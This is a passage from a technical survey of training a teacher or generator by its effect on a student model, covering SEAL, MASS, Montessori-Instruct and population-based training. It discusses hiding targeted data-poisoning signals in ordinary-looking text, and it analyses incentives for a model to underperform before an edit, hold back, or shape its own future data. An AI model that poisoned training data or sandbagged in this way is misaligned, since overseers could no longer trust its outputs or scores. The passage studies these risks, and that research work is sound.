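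Ordinary-looking text can therefore carry a targeted change that a reader would be unlikely to spot. DPG doesn't ensure that the text looks ordinary, but the text stays that way if small choices of wording can satisfy the metric. The evidence on how well the change is hidden is thin, because the researchers published samples without testing whether people or automatic filters could tell them from harmless paraphrases.

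In earlier designs, such as that of Ruiz and colleagues, the reward was meant to track the student's competence. Here, the generator learned to produce a pattern in the signs of GPT-2's weights that is unrelated to the model's purpose. Thrush and colleagues warn that adversaries could use this kind of control for subtle data poisoning, meaning training data that plants a bias or behaviour in whatever model learns from it. The same tools could also be used defensively. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* suggests altering published text so that nobody can profitably train on it without permission.

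### Scoring each text alone

Rewarding a text for its effect on a student is older than DPG. Li, Yu and Xiong (2024), in *Montessori-Instruct*, measured the effect directly. They prepared a student on 1,000 examples, then had a teacher write about 10,000 pairs of an instruction and a response. For each pair, they gave the student one training step on it and recorded the change in the student's loss on a reference dataset:

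$$I(x) = L_{\text{ref}}(\theta) - L_{\text{ref}}(\theta'_x),$$

where $\theta'_x$ stands for the student's parameters after the step on pair $x$. A positive score means that the pair helped.

They matched helpful instructions with harmful ones from the same prompt, which gave 6,792 comparisons. They then trained the teacher on these with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred text in each comparison relative to the other. The trained teacher wrote 10,000 new pairs, and a student was trained on them from scratch. A second round repeated the process with the new student as the judge.

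The teacher was Llama 3 8B Instruct, and the students had 8 billion and 1.1 billion parameters. In the table, the win rate is the share of a student's responses that GPT-4 Turbo preferred to those of a student taught by the untrained teacher, corrected for length. MT-Bench is a conversation test scored out of 10.

| Source of the training data | 8B win rate | 8B MT-Bench | 1.1B win rate | 1.1B MT-Bench |
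|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained teacher | 50% | 6.49 | 50% | 2.15 |
| GPT-4o | 54.95% | 5.92 | 54.02% | 1.93 |
| Trained teacher, first round | 54.92% | 6.90 | 53.25% | 2.49 |
| Trained teacher, second round | 56.82% | 7.09 | 54.52% | 2.50 |

The small trained teacher matched or beat GPT-4o, a much stronger model that was not trained on this student's results. The gains were mostly in conversation, as judged by another language model. The larger student finished within 1.3 points of the baseline on five tests of knowledge and reasoning, and was slightly worse on one.

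This score does reflect the teacher's influence, because the student trains on the text before the test. The training step uses the student's real optimiser, so the score includes Adam's effects without any backward pass through training. But each text needs its own student step and evaluation. Li and colleagues did this for 10,000 texts per round, whereas DPG's experiment with the number 67 scored 98,304 texts from each student run.

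Scoring each text alone also misses how texts combine. Suppose the student is a single number $\theta$, currently 0, and its score is $-\frac{1}{2}(\theta - 1)^2$, which is highest at $\theta = 1$. Each copy of some text raises $\theta$ by 0.01, so a copy scored alone earns about $+0.01$. If the dataset has 150 copies, the student ends at $\theta = 1.5$, past the best value, and the derivative for each copy is $-0.005$. DPG would lower the text's probability, while a method that scores it alone would keep raising it. Rescoring texts with an updated student corrects this only between rounds.

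*Optimsyn* combines its influence-based reward with automatic checks on the text. Its policy writes rubrics, which are short lists of requirements, and a separate teacher model uses each one to write a question and answer. A pair that fails a check for format, triviality or safety receives a fixed penalty, whatever its estimated influence. Such checks would have penalised the word salad in the matrix-size experiment, but a paraphrase with a pattern hidden in its wording would probably pass.

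### Tests by other researchers

In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, an independent group (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) used DPG as one of four ways to produce datasets that look harmless but change a model's behaviour. They wanted a large collection of these datasets so that researchers could practise predicting such effects before training. The eight target behaviours included answering as if in the nineteenth century and losing composure with a rude user.

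Their real target, a language model's judgement of whether a response showed the behaviour, isn't differentiable. As a proxy reward, they used the difference between the trained student's log-probabilities for sample answers that showed the behaviour and for neutral ones. A generator might raise this reward without changing how the student behaves, so they re-scored the finished datasets with stronger judges that had played no part in the search. Of 9,119 candidates from all four methods, 6,575 still raised the behaviour above its usual rate. The two optimisation-based methods, DPG and an evolutionary search, worked consistently across the eight behaviours.

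Ye and colleagues used Qwen3-1.7B as the student during the search. When they trained five other models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on the datasets, 72% of the datasets significantly raised the behaviour in all five. But the effects were often small, and some did not appear again when the researchers repeated the training on the same datasets.

They also tested whether people could tell from a dataset what behaviour it would induce, which Thrush and colleagues had left readers to judge for themselves. In a study of 64 of these datasets, 21 machine-learning researchers tried to pick a behaviour that a given dataset induced. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, which does this well because most datasets induced several of the eight behaviours. A frontier language model was right 86% of the time, partly because it often named a behaviour that two thirds of the datasets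 induced. Automatic screening may therefore catch some effects that people miss, though these results cover all four methods and don't show how easy DPG's own datasets are to detect.

In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) used no teacher. They trained models to continue lists with uniformly random numbers, then estimated how much each number in the replies would push the model towards naming a certain favourite animal. When they trained a new copy and used these estimates to choose which numbers to leave out of the loss, the animal that the model named changed. The estimates were only first-order, so a rough score can be enough to select from existing data, even though a similar one failed as a reward in most of the Stanford experiments.

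The numbers that worked best differed between models, even between models trained by the same recipe from different random starts. This preliminary result contrasts with the wide transfer that Ye and colleagues found. The data may explain the difference, since readable text can shift many models in the same way through its content, while the effect of a random number depends on details of the model.

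## SEAL: a language model rewarded for writing its own training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) introduces SEAL, which trains a language model to write text that a copy of itself can learn from. The reward comes from the copy's test results after it trains on that text. SEAL uses the same weights for the generator and the student, whereas Dataset Policy Gradient uses separate models and starts every round from a fresh student.

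They call this text a self-edit. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program a system uses to change itself. SEAL allows only training data and training settings, such as the step size.

### From a passage to a score

The main experiment teaches new facts to Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The facts come from SQuAD, a collection of encyclopedia passages with about five questions on each. Each round of SEAL has four steps:

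1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of implications, which may be inferences or restatements.
2. A copy of the model trains on the passage and the list, using a LoRA add-on.
3. The copy answers the questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The original model trains on the self-edits that worked best, and the copies play no further part.

A copy can learn from these lists because the writer has the passage in its input and the copy doesn't. Training teaches the copy to produce, without the passage, text that was likely only with it. When the input is the same, a model that trains on its own unfiltered samples learns nothing on average.

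### Keeping the best of five

Zweiger and colleagues first tried GRPO and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), another common policy-gradient method, but found training unstable with both. They switched to ReST-EM, a simpler procedure that samples several self-edits, discards the failures, and fine-tunes the model on the rest.

In the general form of the method, a self-edit gets a reward of 1 if training on it improves the model's performance on the task and 0 otherwise. Fine-tuning on the successful self-edits is a policy gradient on that reward, as with any filtered self-imitation.

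For SQuAD, the researchers used a stricter rule. In each of two rounds, the model wrote five self-edits for each of 50 passages. The researchers trained three copies of the model on each self-edit, using different random seeds, and averaged the three scores. They kept only the self-edit with the highest average for each passage, which amounts to a reward of 1 for the best self-edit and 0 for the other four.

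Selecting the best of five attempts can change a model's habits quickly. If the model writes in a better style 20% of the time, and that style always wins, the chance that at least one of the five attempts uses it is $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%. A model that imitated the winners perfectly would then use the better style 67% of the time, and 99.6% of the time after another round. This calculation is idealised, but it fits the reported learning curve, in which most of the gain came in the first two rounds.

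Noise in the scores slows the process, because each self-edit is scored on only about 15 answers, from three copies answering five questions each. If five self-edits all had a true accuracy of 40% and the answers were independent, the highest score among them would be about 55%. Some of the 50 winners in each round were therefore probably no better than the self-edits they beat.

More samples would help, but each one is slow to score. Training and testing copies of the model for one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds, and a round, which includes 750 fine-tuning runs, took about six hours on two H100 graphics processors. The Reinforcement-Learned Teacher, which has the same number of parameters as SEAL's model, trained on scores for 128,000 explanations. Scoring that many at SEAL's 30 seconds each would have taken 44 days.

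### What the reward added on SQuAD

The test used 200 new passages with 974 questions. In one version, a separate copy of the model learned each passage. In the other, a single copy learned all 200 passages in one training run, with five self-edits per passage.

| Training data for the copy | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
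| Passage and the untrained model's implications | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and SEAL's implications | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone barely changed the model's score. With one passage at a time, data the model wrote before any reward training added 7.0 points to the untrained model's score, and reward training added another 7.3. SEAL scored 0.7 points higher than GPT-4.1, a much larger model, but with 974 questions the standard error of each score is about 1.6 points, so the difference is too small to separate the two.

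With 200 passages, SEAL leads GPT-4.1 by 4.4 points, a gap harder to attribute to chance. But GPT-4.1's data also did worse here than the untrained model's own data, so beating GPT-4.1 means less. SEAL's lead over the untrained model's data shrank from 7.3 points to 2.8. The reward scored each self-edit separately, so it could not measure how a thousand of them would combine in one training run.

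A further experiment is less flattering to the reward. Zweiger and colleagues repeated the single-passage test with four other prompts for the self-edit:

| Instruction to the model | Before rewards | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| List several implications | 39.7% | 47.0% |
| Write a long list of implications | 49.3% | 51.8% |
| Write a very long list of implications | 45.0% | 52.1% |
| Rewrite the passage in a few different ways | 49.4% | 55.6% |
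| Rewrite the passage as questions and answers | 37.3% | 48.7% |

An untrained model told to rewrite the passage scored 49.4%, against 47.0% for the model trained for two rounds on the default prompt. Asking for a long list did nearly as well. In the paper's example, training made the self-edits longer and more detailed, so training on the default prompt may have partly taught the model to write more, which a prompt can request directly.

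The reward still helped under every prompt. The gains ranged from 2.5 to 11.4 points, although the paper describes them all as roughly 6 to 11. GPT-4.1 wrote its data with the default prompt, so its score of 46.3% would probably be higher with a better one.

These scores also can't show how much of the gain comes from better teaching. The same weights write the self-edits and serve as the starting point for the copies, and each round of rewards changes them. The model could improve by writing better self-edits or by learning more quickly from any self-edit. Training a copy of the original model on the trained model's self-edits would separate the two effects.

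### Choosing settings for puzzles

In the second experiment, the self-edit is a choice of training settings rather than text to learn from. The tasks are puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), each with a few pairs of coloured grids that demonstrate a hidden rule and a new grid to transform. A model with 1 billion parameters reads the demonstrations and chooses which ready-made variations of them to train on (rotations or resized grids, for example), the step size, the number of passes, and whether to compute the loss on the whole text or only on the answer. A copy of the model trains with those settings and then attempts the new grid.

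The model trained on 11 puzzles, writing 15 self-edits for each and learning only from those that led to a correct answer. On eight other puzzles, with five self-edits each, training raised the share of self-edits that led to a correct answer from 20% (8 of 40) to 72.5% (29 of 40). Without any fine-tuning, the model solved none of these eight puzzles.

Zweiger and colleagues chose all 19 puzzles because the model could solve them after training with a set of good settings worked out by hand. Those settings therefore score 100%, and so would a model that learned to write them every time without looking at the puzzle. The researchers acknowledge that learning one fixed self-edit does not need a large training set. The jump to 72.5% shows that 11 puzzles were enough to teach a small model which settings tend to work, but not that the model can tailor its training to a particular puzzle or would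 do well on a random sample of ARC.

### The weights appear twice

When teacher and student are separate models, the teacher's parameters affect the score only through the lessons. In SEAL, the same parameters $\theta$ decide which self-edit the model writes and where the copy starts. If $r(e, \theta)$ is the score of a copy that started at $\theta$ and trained on self-edit $e$, written from passage $C$, the objective is $\mathbb{E}_{e \sim p_\theta}[r(e,\theta)]$, and its gradient has two parts:

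$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(e,\theta)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(e \mid C)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta\, r(e,\theta)\right].$$

The first part is the influence term, which makes successful self-edits more likely. The second is the direct term, which changes the starting point so that the same self-edit works better. In SEAL, Zweiger and colleagues keep the influence term and drop the direct term with a stop-gradient on the reward, because the reward has no usable derivative. Repeated retraining in the coin-flip example keeps the direct term and drops the influence term.

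The score still trains the model as a writer through the policy gradient. The stop-gradient removes the direct term, which would train the model to be a better student, and what counts as better would depend on how the reward is defined. Suppose the model scores $w$ before a lesson, on a scale from 0 to 1, and every lesson closes half of the gap to 1. The score after the lesson is $0.5 + 0.5w$, which rises with $w$, so if the reward were the final score, the direct term would train the model to know more before the lesson. The improvement is $0.5 - 0.5w$, which falls as $w$ rises, so if the reward were the improvement, the direct term would train the model to know less before the lesson.

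The general form of SEAL's reward compares the edited copy with the original model, which gives the model an incentive to perform poorly before the edit. The stop-gradient keeps training from acting on this incentive. Neither experiment would have revealed it even without the stop-gradient, because the SQuAD rule compares five copies that all start from the same weights and the ARC rule rewards a correct answer.

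The reward depends on the current weights, so a self-edit that helped last round's model may not help this round's. Zweiger and colleagues therefore generate and score new self-edits with the current model in every round. They also note that the teacher and student could be separate models, with the teacher trained by reinforcement learning to improve the student, which would remove the direct term.

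SEAL needs questions with known answers for every passage, which most text doesn't have. *Self-Adapting Language Models* suggests having the model write its own test questions while it can still see the passage. This would give the model another way to affect its own score. If one reward trained both the self-edits and the questions, the model could raise it by asking easier questions. Training only the self-edits on that reward, and having a separate frozen model write the questions, would avoid this.

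### Practice problems for a single question

Kaya and Rui (2026), in *Test-Time Meta-Adaptation with Self-Synthesis*, also train a model on text it wrote itself, but score the text by meta-gradient. Their method, MASS, prepares a model for one maths problem at a time. During its training, each problem goes through these steps:

1. The model reads the target problem and writes 12 practice problems with solutions.
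2. A small second network, the scorer, gives each practice example a weight between 0 and 1.
3. The model takes two temporary training steps on the weighted examples, then attempts the target problem.
4. A backward pass through both steps gives the derivative of the model's loss on the target problem with respect to each weight.
5. The derivatives train the scorer, and their negatives become the 12 examples' rewards in a GRPO-style update.

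The reward is a per-example influence, as in Dataset Policy Gradient. One temporary student yields 12 rewards, whereas SEAL needs at least one student for each reward. Thrush and colleagues say MASS differentiates through a single training step, but Kaya and Rui report taking two steps and differentiating through both.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model was tested on MATH-500 after training on 1,000 other problems. At test time, it writes six practice examples, trains on them without weighting them, and then answers.

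| Method | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 43.6% |
| Original model, after training on real practice problems | 41.2% |
| Original model, after training on its own practice problems | 46.6% |
| Model trained by GRPO to solve problems | 49.1% |
| MASS, with reference solutions for its target problems | 54.1% |
| MASS, with only a check on final answers | 59.0% |

MASS's lead of almost 10 points over ordinary GRPO is several times the likely sampling error, but it could come from the practice problems, better starting weights, or both. Besides rewarding the practice problems, MASS trains the model to solve the target problems directly, which improves the starting weights. SEAL's update does this only as a side effect. The comparison leaves out the trained MASS model answering without practice, so it doesn't show how much the practice contributes.

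The reward also favours a shortcut. The most useful practice example for a problem is the problem itself with a correct solution, and the model has the problem in its input. A model that learned to write this example would be solving the problem while appearing to teach itself, and its score would rise only as much as its solving improved.

### A horizon of one edit

SEAL trains a copy of the model on each self-edit, uses the copy to score the self-edit, and then discards the copy. The next version of the model trains on the winning self-edits as examples of how to write them. It starts from the current weights, so it inherits nothing the copy learned. Each self-edit's reward is fixed before this training begins, so nothing that happens to later versions can change it.

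SEAL's reward therefore measures the effect of only one edit. A self-edit that taught its passage well would still be rewarded if it left the copy unable to learn anything else or damaged everything the copy already knew, since the test covers only that passage. MASS has the same limit, because it discards each temporary update after one problem.

Two changes would be needed to lengthen the horizon. The model would have to keep each edit and write the next one with the edited weights, and each edit's reward would have to include the scores that follow later edits. Over a stream of $T$ edits with scores $r_1, \dots, r_T$, the update for edit $e_t$ would change from $r_t \nabla \log p(e_t)$ to

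$$\left(\sum_{s=t}^{T} r_s\right) \nabla \log p(e_t).$$

For example, a crammed edit might score 50 on its own passage but lower the score on every later passage by 5, while a careful edit scores 45 and doesn't lower later scores. One-edit credit favours the crammed edit, 50 to 45. If the scores on two later passages also count, the crammed edit gets 40 and the careful edit still gets 45. Both totals leave out what the later passages would have scored anyway, which is the same in either case.

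If each reward is the improvement on a new passage, a longer horizon would also give the model an incentive to make early edits that lower its scores on later passages, because lower starting scores leave more room to improve. For example, when every lesson closes half of the remaining gap, lowering the starting score by 0.2 raises the later improvement by 0.1. Rewarding the final score on each passage avoids this, and so does measuring every improvement on one fixed test, as in Lewandowski and colleagues' reward for learning progress.

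Computing time is a serious obstacle. Scoring a chain of eight edits at 30 to 45 seconds each would take four to six minutes, and the score would give little indication of which edits deserved the credit. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Evolve*, had the same problem with a model that repeatedly rewrites instructions in a prompt. They started with an objective that sums performance over many rounds, then reduced it to a single rewrite because long sequences took a lot of compute and made credit hard to assign.

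The training did prepare the model for long sequences in one respect, because its examples started from instructions that had already been rewritten several times, as they would be at test time. A small model following the instructions scored 67.3% on a database-query benchmark when a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way rewrote them, compared with 65.2% when GPT-5 did. Each rewrite was still rewarded for its immediate effect, and the small model's weights never changed.

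### Forgetting over successive edits

Zweiger and colleagues measured the effect of accumulating edits, which SEAL's reward doesn't take into account. They updated a trained model on up to eight passages in sequence, retesting it on the earlier ones each time. Its accuracy on those passages declined gradually but didn't collapse completely. They suggest adding a penalty for this forgetting to the reward.

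*STABLE* (2025) attributes the problem to SEAL not checking whether an edit overwrites earlier knowledge. It keeps SEAL's way of writing self-edits but adds a gate that tests each edit, then accepts it, scales it down or rejects it. The gate can limit the damage from a bad edit even if the model never learns to avoid writing such edits.

Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, put the penalty into the reward. Their model doesn't write the training data, which a frozen SEAL-trained model prepared in advance. It reads a passage and names up to ten of its own 28 layers, and only those layers then train on the data. The reward is

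$$r_t = \text{accuracy on passage } t - \lambda \times \text{average drop on earlier passages},$$

where each drop is measured from the accuracy just after the model learned that passage. At each passage, the model proposes ten choices of layers. The researchers train a candidate for each, keep the best one, and let the updated model choose the layers for the next passage. After 50 passages they go back to the starting model and train it to prefer the choices that scored higher.

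They then ran each method on a stream of 100 new passages. The table gives accuracy on each passage's questions right after its update, and accuracy on the earlier passages' questions at the end of the stream.

| Method | Just after each update | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 28.17% | 28.17% |
| SEAL-style updates | 13.70% | 1.30% |
| Always the last ten layers | 28.78% | 20.10% |
| Learned layers, no penalty for forgetting | 34.30% | 14.64% |
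| Learned layers, with the penalty | 35.40% | 20.46% |

SEAL-style updating, which changed layers throughout the model, made it forget almost everything. The penalty for forgetting raised final accuracy by about 6 points. But always updating the last ten layers preserved nearly as much, so learning which layers to update mainly helped with new passages. The best updated model answered 20.46% of the questions correctly, compared with 28.17% for a model that had never seen the passages.

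The horizon is longer here than in SEAL, but only in some respects. The edits accumulate, and the stated objective sums the rewards over the whole stream, but in training each choice of layers is judged only by its own immediate reward. The penalty covers only passages the model has already learned, so a choice that made the next passage harder to learn would not be penalized at the time. The model practises choosing layers after earlier edits have changed its weights, but its training does not reward it for changing those weights in a way that helps later.

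A model can also help protect its own abilities without being rewarded for it. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) froze a copy of a model before teaching the model a new task. The copy wrote questions and answers for four older tasks, which were mixed into the new training data. When a 4-billion-parameter model learned a new classification task, its accuracy on four other tasks that the copy had not written about fell by 4.34 points without the extra data and rose by 1.07 points with it. The "self-preservation" in the title need not imply a motive, since the frozen copy wrote what the prompts asked for and its success or failure never changed its weights.

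### A model that keeps its own edits

*Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026) lets the edited model write the next edit, which SEAL does not do. Its 27-billion-parameter model studies its own right and wrong answers to maths problems, inspects its weights, and writes a program that changes some of them directly, rather than writing training data. It produces eight such edits in each generation. The researchers test each edit on 500 problems that the model never sees, and merge the best one into the weights if it beats the current model.

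Over five generations, accuracy on those 500 problems rose from 73.95% to 76.45%. The first edit added 1.20 points, the next three added between 0.10 and 0.70 each, and the fifth generation produced no edit worth keeping. On a separate set of 500 problems not used for selection, accuracy rose from 76.30% to 77.75%. A smaller gain on the second set is expected if some of the winning edits were partly lucky.

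Each accepted edit changes the model that writes all the later ones, but the rule for accepting edits doesn't account for this effect. The rule selects an edit that adds one point now and makes the model worse at writing edits over one that adds half a point and makes the model better at writing them. Later generations can read the programs and scores of earlier ones, so past results affect what the model tries next, but only as text in its input. Later results don't change which earlier edits were kept.

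## Population-based training: how selecting among learners exposes an incentive to shape future data

*Recursive Self-Editing* tests eight edits and keeps the best one. Such selection can change what a system learns to do, even when the training loss stays the same. Krueger and colleagues tested this in 2020 on learners that nobody meant to reward for influencing their own future data.

They call this auto-induced distributional shift, a change in a learner's data caused by its own predictions or actions. If a crash predictor trained in summer is used on snowy roads, its data have shifted, but the predictor didn't cause the change. A collision alarm that makes drivers brake does cause a shift, but a welcome one. They are concerned with cases like the click predictor from the first section, which could raise its score by changing who uses the service (covariate shift) or what a given kind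 of user clicks on (concept shift).

### Copying the best learners over the worst

Population-based training runs many learners side by side, each learning by ordinary gradient steps, while an outer loop periodically compares them. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) divides the comparison into two operations. "Exploit" can replace a learner's weights with those of the best performer, and "explore" randomly changes its hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate (the size of each training step).

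In Krueger and colleagues' version, the outer loop ranks the learners every $T$ training steps by their loss or reward on the last step. It then overwrites the parameters and hyperparameters of the worst 20% with copies from the best 20%. Finally, it randomly changes every learner's hyperparameters, but not its parameters.

Many tuning methods choose only a model's hyperparameters. Population-based training also copies weights between models many times during a run, so it can spread a behaviour that the inner loop's gradient opposes.

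### A worse guess that makes later targets easier

The first test is a prediction task with no inputs. At each step, the learner guesses two random numbers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero. The variance of $y_2$ is always 1, while the variance of $y_1$ is $\sigma^2$ or 0, depending on a hidden state. If the learner's guess for $y_2$ is above 0.5, then $y_1$ will be exactly zero at the next step. (The paper's introduction swaps the two targets, and this description follows its formal definition.)

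Guessing zero for both numbers minimizes the expected total squared error on the current step, which is then $1 + \sigma^2$. A learner that always guesses just over 0.5 for $y_2$ adds 0.25 to its error on that number but makes $y_1$ perfectly predictable, so its total is about 1.25, compared with 2 for guessing zero when $\sigma^2 = 1$.

Ordinary gradient descent doesn't find this. On average, its gradient pulls the guess for $y_2$ back to zero, because each update treats the targets as given and so leaves out the data-influence term, as repeated retraining does in the coin-flip example. A learner passes the test if its guess stays near zero, and fails to the extent that it guesses above 0.5.

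Selection can favor learners that guess too high only if some already do, and noise can produce them. Suppose each update moves the guess a fraction $\eta$ of the way to the latest target. The guess then has a long-run standard deviation of $\sqrt{\eta/(2-\eta)}$. At $\eta = 0.01$ this is 0.07, and the guess practically never reaches 0.5. At $\eta = 1$ the guess equals the latest target, which is above 0.5 about 31% of the time. Krueger and colleagues started their learners with learning rates between 0.01 and 1, so some populations probably contained learners that often guessed too high by chance.

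### A game against one's past self

The second test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, although both do better if neither does. Here the learner's opponent is its own previous move:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Whatever happened last round, defecting gives 1/2 more reward than cooperating in the current round, but it lowers the next round's reward by 1. A learner that always defects averages −1/2 per round, and one that always cooperates averages 0.

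Krueger and colleagues wanted a learner that cares only about the current round. Such a learner has no reason to shape its future data, since doing so can only help it in later rounds, so defecting is the right behaviour in this test. The learner doesn't see its last move. It has one parameter, the logit of its probability $p$ of defecting, and the inner loop updates this parameter by REINFORCE using only the current round's reward.

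The current-round gradient on this logit is $p(1-p)/2$, or $+0.125$ at $p = 0.5$, which pushes towards defecting. A learner that keeps the same $p$ has an average reward of $-p/2$, whose gradient at $p = 0.5$ is $-0.125$, which pushes towards cooperating. The difference of $-0.25$ is the effect of each move on the next round's reward, which the inner update omits.

The learners passed both tests almost every time without an outer loop, but large populations often failed under population-based training. Learners in these populations guessed above 0.5 in the prediction task and cooperated in the game, even though the loss, rewards and inner updates were unchanged.

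### Why large populations and short intervals fail

Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, and found that failure required both a large enough population and short intervals between selections. Size matters because a larger population is more likely to include players that start out cooperating at least 90% of the time. Each player's initial logit is drawn at random from a standard normal distribution, so about 1.4% of players start this way. A population of 10 has a 13% chance of including at least one, a population of 100 has a 76% chance, and a population of 1,000 will contain about 14. These players tend to score well when the outer loop compares players, so it copies them.

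Between comparisons, the inner loop pushes every player towards defecting. If the interval is long, it can turn the cooperators into defectors before the outer loop next acts, leaving few to select. The learning rate probably matters too, because the outer loop copies it along with the weights, and a cooperator with a small learning rate stays a cooperator for longer.

One explanation for the failures is that the outer loop judges players over a longer period than the inner loop does. To test this, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE on the sum of the last $T$ rewards. This loop caused cooperation only when $T$ was greater than 1. The reward table gives a similar result. Over $T$ rounds, cooperating costs 1/2 each time and pays 1 in each later round within the window, so a player that always cooperates beats one that always defects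 by

$$(T-1) - \frac{T}{2} = \frac{T}{2} - 1.$$

This is −1/2 for one round, zero for two, and 4 for ten.

A longer period can't be the whole explanation, because population-based training failed even at $T = 1$, when it compares players on a single round. Their second explanation is that a player's current move is correlated with its previous one, since the same weights produced both. A player that cooperates in the compared round probably also cooperated in the round before, so its score includes the benefit of that earlier move.

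They illustrate this with five players that all cooperate and earn 0. After each round, the best player's weights overwrite the worst player's. One player switches to defecting, earns 1/2, and overwrites another. In the next round, the original defector is penalized for its own last move and earns −1/2, while its copy plays a game in which the last move was to cooperate, so it earns 1/2. If we continue with the rewards in the table, both defectors earn −1/2 a round later. The cooperators still earn 0, so they begin to overwrite the defectors, and defection doesn't take over.

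### A failure with no outer loop

If correlation is enough, a learner might fail without any selection. Krueger and colleagues tested this with Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action and usually takes the one with the higher estimate. They set the learner to ignore future rewards, so each estimate was the average reward it had received for that action. The learner acted at random one time in ten.

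If the previous move were independent of the current one, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, and the learner would settle on defecting. In practice, the learner tends to repeat its moves. The first defection after a spell of cooperation earns 1/2, but each one after that earns −1/2, so the average for defecting soon falls towards the average for cooperating. The two estimates can stay almost equal, in which case the learner keeps returning to cooperation.

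In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. The full set of 30 runs, including those five, had 10 failures. Cooperation also persisted in longer runs of 50,000 steps.

These failures depended on how the learners started. Each had one invented memory of defecting twice in a row and began its first game as if it had just cooperated. Without this kind of start, the learner always learned to defect. The result is therefore weak evidence about how often Q-learning fails, but it shows that a learner set to value only immediate reward may not behave that way.

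### A simulated news feed

The two tests are as simple as possible, so that a revealed incentive will almost certainly be pursued. Krueger and colleagues also built a slightly richer simulation of news recommendation, with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives and a small neural network predicts which article the user will click. The article it puts at the top then changes the audience in two ways:

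- The user's type becomes more or less likely to return, in proportion to its interest in the article.
- The type's interest in that kind of article rises, at the expense of its interest in the others.

The simulation's rules make the audience change under any recommender, so the experiment measured how much more it changed under selection. Twenty recommenders ran in parallel, each with its own audience. Every ten steps, the outer loop copied the most accurate over the least accurate, without altering any settings. The experiment included 20 trials with selection and 20 without, using matched random seeds.

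Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests shift further and faster and the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user.

Some of this could be a side effect of better predictions, so Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders with the same accuracy. Selection was associated with less change in the audience than ordinary training when accuracy was below 60%, and with more change when it was above 60%. They conclude that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive.

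That reading is plausible, but accuracy in this simulation partly results from the change in the audience. A recommender has an easier job when its audience has shrunk to one type of user, so a score above 60% may reflect a simpler audience as well as a stronger learner. The pattern also held only when the initial mix of users was roughly even and the audience's make-up changed faster than its interests. The simulation shows that selection can speed up changes in the audience, but not how much this happens in real news feeds.

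### Swapping environments between learners

Krueger and colleagues' remedy is context swapping, which separates a learner from the results of its earlier actions. With $N$ learners and $N$ copies of the environment, each learner moves to the next copy after every step. If $N$ is larger than the number of steps between selections, no learner visits the same copy twice before the next selection.

In the game, a cooperating player still loses 1/2, but whoever plays that copy next gains 1. Cooperation therefore lowers a player's score and raises a rival's. Selection depends on relative scores, so it now favours defecting, as the inner loop does.

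Swapping brought cooperation and high guesses close to the levels seen without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, where players still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In the Q-learning experiments, no run with swapping produced mostly cooperative behaviour.

The incentive to cooperate remains under swapping, since a population of cooperators averages 0 per round and a population of defectors averages −1/2. If someone trained many such populations and repeatedly replaced the worst with copies of the best, cooperation would probably return.

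In the news simulation, swapping had no significant effect on how far or how fast selection changed the audience. Without selection, it mainly made learning worse. Krueger and colleagues think swapping is unsuited to this case because the audiences become different from one another, so the best recommendation for one may be wrong for another. Swapping works when the same behaviour is best in every copy of the environment, as in the two tests.

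### From learners to teachers

None of these learners taught another model, but a developer who keeps the teachers with the best students is running the same kind of loop. In the two-lesson example, this selection would spread lesson B even if every gradient step pushed the teachers towards lesson A, just as selection spread cooperation in the game. Inspecting only the teachers' loss would therefore not reveal the student-based reward.

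It is harder to infer how strong the effect would be for teachers that write text. In these tests, a learner could influence its data through one number, so some learners did so by chance before any selection. Shaping a student through text may require thousands of coordinated word choices, which random differences between a few teachers are unlikely to produce. Picking the best of eight teachers also gives at most 3 bits of information, whereas Dataset Policy Gradient used 1,024 separate rewards per student run to teach its generator a 32-character code. Occasional selection by hand can therefore favour a general habit, such as writing longer explanations, far more easily than a precise hidden signal.

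A recommender also keeps the audience it has shaped, whereas most of the teachers in earlier sections get a new or reset student each time. Systems that keep one student over many rounds are closer parallels. In the repeated version of *Ask to Distill*, for example, a question writer rewarded over all rounds could gain by holding back. Suppose holding back loses it 5 points in one round and gains it 8 in the next. If the developers swapped students between several writers, the one that held back would lose 5 and a rival would gain 8.

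Swapping would also remove the credit for useful preparation. If a teacher spent four sessions on groundwork, the next teacher would get the benefit, and the first would look worse than one that gave drills. Students taught differently also diverge, as the audiences did, so the method might work as poorly with real students as it did in the news simulation. Starting each round with a fresh student avoids this divergence but requires training a new student each time.

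### Agents scored on the models they train

Since 2026, researchers have also tested how well language-model agents, which write and run code for hours with little supervision, can train other models. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a base model of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, a target test and ten hours on one graphics processor. The agent finds or writes the training data, chooses the method, and submits a trained model, whose score on the test becomes the agent's score.

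*TrainExplorer* (2026) writes the agent's problem as

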